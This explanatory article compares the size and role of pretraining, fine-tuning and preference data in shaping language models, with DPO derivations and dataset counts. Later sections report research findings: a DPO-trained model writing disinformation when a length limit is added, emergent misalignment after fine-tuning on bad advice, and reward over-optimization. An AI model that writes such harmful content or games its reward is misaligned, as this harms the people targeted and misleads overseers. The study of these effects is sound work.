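# How alignment data compares in size and role with pretraining and fine-tuning data in shaping language model behaviour

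## What are the stages of training, and what data does each use?

Developers train a large language model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, in stages that use different kinds of data. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of general text. Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller set of selected documents. Post-training covers everything afterwards. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model imitates example answers. The model then learns from judgements that one answer is better than another (preference training), and after that from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

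"Alignment data" is a loose term for data that developers add to shape a model's behaviour, mainly preference comparisons. These comparisons make up a tiny share of a model's training data, and researchers disagree about how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from them and how much was already present after pretraining. Any answer has to start with what a single training item looks like at each stage and how training uses it.

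Most of the detail in this section comes from two model families. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe was the standard for several years. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and checkpoints from every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

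### Pretraining, midtraining and demonstrations

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) uses the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old" as an example. Pretraining exposes a model to a good deal of text about the moon landing before it receives this prompt. Olmo 3's pretraining text comes from web pages, scientific PDFs, code, mathematical pages and Wikipedia, including the Simple English edition. A pretraining item might be an encyclopedia article that opens "Apollo 11 landed two astronauts on the Moon in July 1969" and continues for pages. No part of the article is marked as a question or an answer, and the model is trained to predict every token from the tokens before it.

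Write z₁, z₂ and so on for the tokens of the article, and π(zₜ | z₁ … zₜ₋₁) for the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The next-token loss is

L = −Σₜ log π(zₜ | z₁ … zₜ₋₁)

If the model gives "Moon" a probability of 0.5 where the article has that word, the token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.61. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss.

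Pretraining produces a base model, which mostly just continues text. Lambert gave the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. It added George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a list on a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, replied with a full sentence about Bush and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

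Midtraining uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but different documents. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had another model write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages, so one item might be a paragraph on Apollo 11 followed by "Who stayed in orbit? Michael Collins." They also added demonstrations and step-by-step reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training. In a test on an intermediate version, the mix with this material beat a mix of the same size without it on every base-model measure. The team formatted the demonstrations as plain text, with blank lines between turns. When they left in the special markers that chat software puts around each turn, the model printed those markers in its output, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0.

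In SFT the moon prompt finally appears as a prompt. A demonstration consists of the prompt x and one good answer y, perhaps three short sentences about a rocket and two astronauts. The loss is

L_SFT = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining on different data, except that the loss is summed only over the answer's tokens. The prompt serves as context, and the model isn't trained to write prompts. Developers also change settings such as the batch size and learning rate. If SFT sharply changes a model's manner, the change must come from the text and the settings, because the form of the objective is the same.

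About 40 contractors supplied the human data for InstructGPT, including the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first pass, but further passes improved people's ratings of the model's answers. The two measures can differ because the loss measures how closely the model imitates one particular answer, while a rater may be happy with many others. Demonstrations for newer open models often come from other models. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 generated many of the reasoning traces and answers.

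One more piece of arithmetic carries over to the later stages. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, set out:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the SFT loss on a demonstration is the negative log-probability of its answer.

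### Preference comparisons and RLHF

A preference comparison has a prompt, two answers and a label marking which answer is preferred. In Lambert's pair for the moon prompt, the first answer begins "People built a special rocket to go to the moon" and the second begins "The Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969". Both are accurate, but only the first suits a six-year-old, so it is the chosen answer and the second is the rejected one.

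Ouyang and colleagues collected such pairs by having contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Pairs can also be made without human judges. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took each chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and each rejected answer from a much weaker one with 0.6 billion, relying on the difference in ability instead of judging each pair.

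Since judges disagree, the usual model of their choices yields a probability. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of A beating B depends on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Here σ is the logistic function, so equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change these probabilities.

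Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first estimates the rewards and then trains the language model to earn them. The estimate comes from a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed its last layer, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and an answer, with the loss

L_RM = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The reward model's training loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its 175-billion-parameter language model, partly because training a reward model of the larger size was sometimes unstable.

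The language model then writes its own answers to a fresh set of prompts. This second step needs no labels, because the reward model scores whatever the language model writes. The objective is to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of this step. KL divergence measures how far the two have moved apart: it is the average, over answers that π writes, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). The number β sets the price of moving. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to pursue this objective.

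Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made the model worse than its GPT-3 base on some public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They added a third term to the objective, the log-probability of ordinary pretraining text, so that some updates repeated the pretraining task while others were meant to increase reward. This greatly reduced these declines in performance, and contractors liked the answers about as much as before.

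### From the RLHF objective to DPO

RLHF requires a separate reward model and a steady supply of new answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that the same objective can be optimized with a loss computed directly from preference comparisons.

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the average, over the answers that π writes, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

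Define a new distribution that multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective for the prompt then becomes −β · KL(π ‖ π_r) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first is at most zero, which it equals only when π equals π_r. So π_r is the model that maximizes the RLHF objective.

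Nobody can compute Z(x), since it runs over every answer that a model could write. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels when this expression goes into it. What remains is a probability that A beats B, written entirely in terms of two language models. Put the model in training in the place of π_r, take minus the logarithm, and the result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

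L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)] )

Each of the two terms inside σ acts as an implicit reward for one answer, equal to β times the increase in that answer's log-probability since preference training began.

Some invented numbers for the moon prompt show the loss at work. Let β be 0.1. Suppose the reference model gives the child's answer A a log-probability of −42 and the encyclopedic answer B one of −38, which makes B about 55 times as likely as A. At the start the trained model is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. After some training the figures might be these:

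| Answer | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, trained model | Change | Implicit reward (β × change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| B (rejected) | −38 | −43 | −5 | −0.5 |

The difference in implicit reward between A and B is now 0.7, σ(0.7) is 0.668, and the loss has dropped to 0.403. The next update again raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B. The strength of the update is β × σ(rejected answer's implicit reward − chosen answer's implicit reward). It has fallen from 0.05 at the start to 0.033, because a pair has less influence as the model ranks it correctly by a wider margin. If training had gone wrong and A's implicit reward were 2 lower than B's, the strength would be 0.088. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make a model's output degenerate.

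The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the trained model's log-probabilities were −44 for A and −49 for B, the loss would be lower still, at 0.341, although the chosen answer would be less likely than before training. The lost probability would have gone to answers outside the pair.

### What the reference model does

The formula for π_r rescales the reference model's probabilities according to the reward. Suppose the reference model finds one answer e⁵⁰ times as likely as another. With β at 0.1, the unlikely answer needs a reward 5 higher than the other's to become equally likely. In the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 5 means that judges would prefer it more than 99% of the time. A modest preference therefore cannot make an answer likely if the reference model gives it almost no probability, unless β is very small.

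The reference model is normally the SFT checkpoint, whose probabilities result from all the web pages, midtraining documents and demonstrations used in earlier training. Preference training starts from these probabilities and discourages departures from them, which ties it to the earlier data. RLHF does this with an explicit penalty. In DPO, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the constraint is implicit and enters only through the reference probabilities in the loss. When no SFT checkpoint was available, Rafailov and colleagues made a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

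Rafailov and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. It keeps the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model is accurate only for such answers. It also keeps the answers varied, since without it the model may settle on a few that score highly. Ouyang and colleagues were similarly concerned about over-optimization, in which the model learns to score highly in ways that people would not endorse.

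The penalty only partly limits how far the model drifts from the reference model, though. A DPO update computes probabilities only for the two answers in each pair, so the loss does not directly measure drift on other prompts. Developers also choose β, which sets the strength of the penalty, and some later stages drop the penalty altogether.

### Tasks with checkable answers

The last stage is usually reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each training item consists of a prompt and a way to check the answer, and it need not include an example answer. The moon prompt could become "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old in exactly three sentences, without the word 'spacecraft'." For prompts of this type in the Olmo 3 data, small programs test each constraint and return a reward of 1 if the answer meets them all and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the checker compares the final result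 with a known one, and for code it runs tests.

The model writes a group of answers to the prompt, and each answer is scored by its reward minus the group's average. The update makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If three of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.375, so each passing answer scores +0.625 and each failing answer −0.375. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Ettinger and colleagues removed such groups from training.

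They also removed the KL penalty, and report that this did not destabilize training or cause over-optimization. The model's earlier training still limits it, because it can earn reward only for answers that it already writes at least occasionally. Zhao and colleagues build their survey around this point. SFT and the common form of DPO train on answers from outside the model, which can show it behaviour that it would not reliably produce by itself, while RLHF and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards train on the model's own current answers.

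This stage is less distinct from preference training than the names suggest. Part of the Olmo 3 reinforcement learning data is general chat, where no program can verify the answers, so another language model scores each one between 0 and 1.

### Departures from the usual order

Developers have rearranged these stages nearly every year. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the changes, and a selection follows.

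| Model | Date | Stages after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | SFT, reward model, reinforcement learning against the reward model |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds, each with a reward model that filters sampled answers, then SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning, SFT on filtered samples, more reinforcement learning |
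| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | SFT, several specialist models, distillation into one model |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, on agentic tasks and on general tasks |

Even SFT is optional. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, and Ettinger and colleagues trained versions of Olmo 3 the same way to study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning.

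The specialist pattern spread quickly in 2026. Lambert and Timbers attribute this partly to conflicts between skills, since training on mathematics, code and agentic work in a single reinforcement learning run eventually improves some at the expense of others. Training a separate model for each skill avoids the conflict, but the developer must then combine the models. The obvious method is to average their parameters. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a see-saw effect when this is done, in which one skill improves and another declines. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also treats the gains from parameter merging in large language models as unreliable, and uses merging only to prepare a model for distillation.

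Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced, merges the specialists' behaviour instead. In *Motif 3* (2026), for example, the general SFT model is the student and seven specialists are its teachers. The student writes an answer, the specialist in the relevant subject assigns a probability to each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) applies the procedure to twelve specialists, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) counts more than ten in DeepSeek's V4. The variants differ in how much of a teacher's output they use. Motif 3 uses only the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. The DeepSeek team compared probabilities across the entire vocabulary because, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the single-token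 estimate takes less compute but is noisy and often makes training unstable.

This procedure also uses KL divergence, with a specialist in place of RLHF's reference model. In Solar Open 2, this divergence is the whole objective, with no separate reward. Motif 3 drops the penalty for diverging from the reference model, so nothing in the loss keeps the student close to its SFT behaviour, and it can forget things it knew before. *Branch and Consolidate* reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra guards against this forgetting by using an earlier checkpoint of the student as an additional teacher for areas that no specialist covers. If such a pipeline trains a specialist on preference comparisons, those comparisons affect the final model only through the probabilities that the specialist assigns to the student's tokens.

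## How large is each dataset?

Pretraining uses far more text than any later stage. In Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models with published token counts, the pretraining text is more than a hundred times as long as all the post-training data. Preference comparisons are only part of that post-training data, and how small they look depends on whether one counts examples, tokens, bits, computing time or money.

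The table below starts with two older models. Ouyang and colleagues published the dataset sizes for InstructGPT, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives those for Meta's open model of that name. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues give the token counts and the data for Think, the reasoning version. The counts for Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning trace, come from *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), which lists the sizes of the released files. The token counts for Hugging Face's open 3-billion-parameter model, introduced in *SmolLM3* (2025), come from its model card and from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes the Arabic–English model in the last row, which is built on Google's Gemma 3 4B.

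| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens | Demonstrations | Preference comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 300 billion | no separate stage | 12,725 | 33,207 rankings, giving 199,000 to 1.2 million pairs |
| Llama 2-Chat (2023) | 2 trillion | no separate stage | 27,540 | 1,418,091, plus about 1.5 million from public sets |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 11.2 trillion | 140 billion | 37.5 billion tokens in all post-training sets | part of the same total |
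| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | 5.93 trillion | 100 billion, plus 50 billion to extend the context | 2,268,468 | 200,000 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B (2025) | as for Think | as for Think | 2,152,112 | 259,922 |
| Arabic–English model (2026) | those of Gemma 3 4B | 50 billion | about 2.94 million | about 195,000 |

Olmo 3 has two comparison sets, one for the Think model and one for the Instruct model, which is why sources cite both 200,000 and 260,000 as the size. The Instruct model starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so it was trained on both sets of demonstrations, about 4.4 million in total.

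### InstructGPT

OpenAI built InstructGPT on GPT-3, whose largest version was trained on an estimated 300 billion tokens. That version has 175 billion parameters, and training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. The estimate uses a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token.

The human data is tiny by comparison. Of the 12,725 prompts for demonstrations, contractors wrote 11,295 and customers of OpenAI's API submitted the rest. The contractors had to write prompts because customers rarely sent GPT-3 anything phrased as an instruction. The demonstrations cover fewer than 12,725 distinct instructions, because the team made several from one instruction by attaching different worked examples to it. Answers averaged 38 tokens for the contractors' prompts and 88 for the customers', for a total of roughly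 555,000 tokens, or one for every 540,000 tokens of pretraining data.

Customers supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used for the rankings. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs, which explains the wide range in the table. The number of pairs exaggerates the amount of data because pairs from the same ranking overlap. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking holds at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent judgements would hold. Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted within a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together. The PPO stage then used another 31,144 customer prompts.

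Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and PPO, including the updates on pretraining text, took 60. Together they took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

This small addition had a large effect on human ratings. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Raters also preferred a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning to GPT-3 prompted with examples, and reinforcement learning from the rankings raised ratings further.

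Larger datasets of a different kind were less effective. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a public collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions, and did the same with a similar collection, T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models also did slightly worse than the one trained on 12,725 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public collections favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, whereas about 57% of their customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

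The result for the 1.3-billion-parameter model is based on raters' preferences on one mix of requests. The test prompts came from the same service as the training prompts, although from different customers, and the main raters had also produced training data. A separate group of contractors who had produced no training data ranked the models in much the same way, so the gain does not only reflect particular raters' tastes. However, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully when questions invite common falsehoods. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment would be more cost-effective than training larger models, but they limited this conclusion to their customers' tasks.

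### Llama 2 and the price of human judgements

Meta's team put far more of its effort into comparisons, collecting 1,418,091 of them, or about 51 for each of its 27,540 demonstrations. It started fine-tuning with public demonstrations, but results improved when it set millions of these aside in favour of a much smaller set from its own contractors. The team also examined 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written. Paying people to write answers had therefore become less useful, so the team shifted its budget towards paying them to compare answers.

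For each comparison, a contractor wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model, chose one, and rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better or unsure". Conversations averaged 3.9 turns, and answers averaged 234 tokens. The team collected comparisons in weekly batches so that it could train the reward model on answers from each new version of Llama 2-Chat. It also used about 1.5 million public comparisons, more than a million of them from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

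This dataset may have cost about as much as pretraining, although the answers in its comparisons amount to only about 660 million tokens, against 2 trillion for pretraining. Touvron and colleagues report 3.3 million GPU-hours for pretraining all four sizes of Llama 2. That would cost $6.6 million at $2 an hour, the rate that Ettinger and colleagues use for a newer chip. Meta's price per comparison is not public, but the comparisons would have cost the same amount at $4.67 each, a plausible price for several minutes of writing and reading. This estimate leaves out salaries and failed experiments, and a lower hourly rate for Meta's older chips would reduce the break-even price.

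### Open models since 2025

Newer open models are trained on far more demonstrations than comparisons. Olmo 3 Think has 11 demonstrations for each comparison, and the Arabic–English model has 15. The shift had begun with the Allen Institute's earlier OLMo 2. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reused the post-training data of the 1-billion-parameter version, which has 866,138 demonstrations and 378,301 comparisons, about 2.3 to one.

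Demonstrations have grown in number because other models now write them and can answer the same prompt many times. About 753,000 of Olmo 3 Think's demonstrations come from one set of mathematics problems that repeats each prompt 16 times, which implies only about 47,000 distinct problems. The 12,725 demonstrations for InstructGPT are hard to compare with the 2.27 million for Olmo 3, because the newer ones contain long reasoning traces and many share a prompt.

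The term "alignment data" can also be misleading, because safety data may be only a small share of the comparisons. Of the 200,000 prompts in the Olmo 3 Think comparisons, 11,881 (about 6%) come from safety datasets, while mathematics, code and science together supply over 60,000. Safety data makes up about 4% of the demonstrations for the 7-billion-parameter Think model. In the Arabic–English project, the team derived about 2,800 demonstrations and 5,400 comparisons from normative frameworks to shape the model's conduct, and added them to an existing pipeline. They make up 0.1% of the final demonstrations and just under 3% of the comparisons.

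Developers count training data in different ways. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese family of open models, measures SFT data in chunks of 64,000 tokens. Six of the SFT sources supply about 1.4 billion training tokens, which cannot be converted directly into a number of demonstrations. The family also has separate DPO datasets for its 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, so a single count of preference comparisons would not describe both.

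SmolLM3's totals depend on how its training stages are named. Hugging Face uses "midtraining" for training on 140 billion tokens of reasoning data, which it counts as part of post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* instead applies the term to the last 3.2 trillion of the 11.2 trillion pretraining tokens. It also gives the size of SmolLM3's post-training data as 37.5 billion unique tokens. If that total includes the reasoning data, the model must have trained on the data several times to reach 140 billion.

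Midtraining has grown as well. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a midtraining run of 500 billion tokens, five times the size of Olmo 3's main midtraining stage. The data mix contained about 380 billion unique tokens. Most of the gain on two tests of software repair came within the first 100 billion tokens of training. Scores on a third test, which covers several programming languages, kept improving until the end of the run.

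### How the ratio changes with the unit

Olmo 3 gives enough detail to compare pretraining with preference training in several units. The token and bit rows use the Instruct comparisons, and the computing time row uses the 32-billion-parameter Think model.

| Unit | Base model | Preference training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5.93 trillion | at most 2.1 billion | at least 2,800 to 1 |
| Bits | 24 terabytes of text | 32 kilobytes of labels | 730 million to 1 |
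| GPU-hours | 1.04 million | at most 1,150 for one run | at least 900 to 1 |

The upper limit on tokens assumes that both sequences in every pair fill the 4,096 tokens that *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* allows in its own runs, though most will be shorter. The GPU-hours come from the schedule that Ettinger and colleagues published. Pretraining, midtraining and context extension took about 47 days, the first 9.5 on 512 GPUs and the rest on 1,024. A DPO learning-rate sweep took 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $2.1 million for the base model and no more than $2,300 for one DPO run. Neither figure includes the cost of producing the data, which for comparisons includes generating two answers to every prompt.

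Comparing the datasets in bits gives the most extreme ratio and also the most misleading one. A label that marks one of two answers as better holds at most one bit, so the 259,922 labels hold at most about 32 kilobytes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* allows four bytes for each pretraining token, which comes to 23.7 terabytes for 5.93 trillion tokens.

The calculation understates the information in the comparisons because it counts only the labels, while DPO also uses the text of both answers. Llama 2's vocabulary, for example, has 32,000 tokens, so 15 bits can specify any one of them. Two answers of 234 tokens each therefore take about 7,000 bits to write down, whereas the label takes one bit, or three if it also records one of four grades of preference.

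How much of this text is new to the model depends on where it came from. Llama 2's answers came from variants of Llama 2-Chat, so most of the outside information was in the contractors' prompts and judgements. The answers for Olmo 3 Think came from two versions of Qwen 3, Alibaba's open model. The chosen answer always came from the larger version, so one rule produced all 200,000 labels. Nearly everything Olmo 3 Think can learn from that dataset is in the prompts and the differences between the two versions' answers.

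The pretraining figure overstates how much information the data contains, because four bytes are more than a token needs and much of a web page is easy to predict from the preceding text. If a model already gives the next token a probability of one half, seeing that token provides one bit, however much disk space it takes. Neither 24 terabytes nor 32 kilobytes measures how much a model learns. A small amount of data can change behaviour considerably if the model already has the relevant abilities.

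### The growth of post-training

Post-training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost, and argues that open models perform poorly on hard tasks partly because their developers spend too little on post-training.

Most of this growth seems to come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not break down the budget, but DeepSeek trained specialist models in six domains (mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of agentic work) with what it calls large-scale reinforcement learning. In the final reinforcement learning stage, rules determine the reward for success on reasoning and agentic tasks. Only general tasks use a reward model, which grades each answer against criteria written for that prompt. For the agentic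 tasks alone, DeepSeek generated over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts.

Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days spent on the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model. Supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates used about 37,000 GPU-hours, far more than a DPO run. After the release, another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs produced Olmo 3.1 Think. This took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 11% of the compute used for the base model.

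The dataset for this run is small, with 104,869 prompts. About four-fifths of them cover mathematics, code or precise instruction-following, where a program can check the result. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate its own training text. Answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about five times as much compute as updating the model. The number of prompts is a poor measure of the size of such a stage, since the same prompts can be used for a run of five days or 26.

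The rise in post-training compute is weak evidence that preference datasets have grown. Between InstructGPT and Olmo 3 Think, the number of demonstrations grew nearly 180-fold, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a major use of compute. The number of comparisons did not follow this trend. Both of Olmo 3's comparison sets are less than a fifth the size of Meta's from 2023. The Olmo team tuned the size of the comparison set because stopping training early gave better results.

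### From human to AI-generated comparisons

The source of the comparisons has also changed. People judged the answers for InstructGPT and Llama 2. For OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, the Allen Institute collected answers from a varied pool of models and had a language model judge them. Ettinger and colleagues found this method less suitable for Olmo 3 Think, because few open models exposed their reasoning traces and the pool would have been small. They relied instead on the gap in ability between the two Qwen models. The Instruct set combines such pairs with pairs that a GPT model judged.

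People still contribute to these datasets, mostly through the prompts. About 40,700 of the 200,000 prompts for Olmo 3 Think come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Human judgements may also enter indirectly, since any preferences that Alibaba trained into Qwen 3 can show up in the answers it writes.

The change from human-labelled to AI-generated pairs makes counts from different years hard to compare. Each of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons required a contractor's time, and the team had to keep buying new ones as the model improved. An AI-generated pair takes only the compute to write two answers and perhaps to judge them, so a developer can produce hundreds of thousands and discard the less useful ones. The labels also differ in meaning. A contractor's label records which answer one person preferred under Meta's guidelines, while a label in the Olmo 3 Think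 set records only which model wrote the answer.

### What the leading laboratories do not publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the number of pretraining tokens, demonstrations or comparisons behind their current models. The detailed figures for InstructGPT date from 2022 and describe a model built on GPT-3. Companies that release a model's parameters often give only partial information about its training. Meta gave the size of Llama 2's pretraining set but described its contents as "a new mix of publicly available online data". DeepSeek gives the relative size of its post-training budget as a single figure covering reasoning, agentic work and human preferences.

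The missing figures matter most for human comparisons. The teams behind Olmo 3 and the Arabic–English model had modest budgets and could use answers from stronger models. A laboratory with the strongest model has no better one to copy, and it has more money for annotation and a vast supply of prompts from its own users. It may use far more human judgement than Olmo 3 did, or it may have replaced most of that judgement with AI judges that follow written guidelines. Public information does not show which, so the ratios for open models may not hold for the assistants that most people use.

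## How can one tell which data caused a behaviour?

The size of a dataset does not reliably predict its effect. Researchers usually count a dataset as a cause of a behaviour if the model would have behaved differently without it. A single training run can't both include and exclude the same data, so they approximate the comparison. They compare checkpoints from before and after a training stage, retrain with one dataset changed, vary the amount of data, or use the trained model to estimate the effect of single examples.

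### Comparing checkpoints

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire compared OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO. When they asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, both checkpoints always refused. When they added "no more than 50 words", the SFT checkpoint still always refused, but the DPO checkpoint complied in 95% of attempts. Compliance also rose sharply across 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with an instruction about form.

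This places the change in the DPO stage but doesn't isolate its cause, because SFT and DPO differ in loss, learning rate and number of updates as well as data. The behaviour may also depend on abilities from pretraining that DPO merely brought out.

*Where do LLM values come from* extends the comparison to every training stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. It uses 43,960 queries that each set two values against each other, and a language model judges which value the answer favours. Values shifted most during the Instruct model's SFT and DPO, and least during reinforcement learning. SFT moved the model towards values associated with safety, and DPO partly reversed this. Comparisons with the base model are harder to interpret because some of the apparent change in values may come from the model learning to reply at all.

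### Retraining with different data

Researchers can retrain a model on changed data while keeping the other settings fixed. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the resulting model's answers to a varied set of test questions were misaligned. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data leads to harmful answers on other subjects. Retraining without a random fifth of the examples barely changed the rate.

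Random removal is a necessary control because removing any examples shortens training. The team trained 12 models for each condition, varying the initialization and data order, to separate the effect of the data from chance.

Removing a dataset can still fail to reveal a cause. If two datasets teach the same behaviour, removing either one alone may change nothing, even though removing both would eliminate the behaviour.

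Varying the amount of data shows whether more of it keeps helping. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models on up to 10,000 examples for tasks such as mathematics and coding. Accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. But each model made three passes over its examples, so a larger dataset also meant more updates. Researchers can separate the effect of more data from the effect of more updates by repeating examples in the smaller datasets until the number of updates matches. When Paulo and colleagues did this in their filtering experiments, the results hardly changed.

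### Influence functions

Retraining a model without each example in turn would take far too much computation. Influence functions, a method from statistics, use the trained model to estimate each example's effect. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) first applied them to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters.

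Let θ be the model's parameters, L(z, θ) the loss on a training example z, and f(θ) a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The influence of z on f is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The symbol ∇ means the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter, so −∇L(z, θ) is the direction in which training on z pushes the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and multiplying by its inverse reduces movement in directions where that loss would rise steeply. Multiplying by ∇f(θ) then converts the remaining movement into a change in behaviour. With N training examples, adding another copy of z changes f by about I(z)/N.

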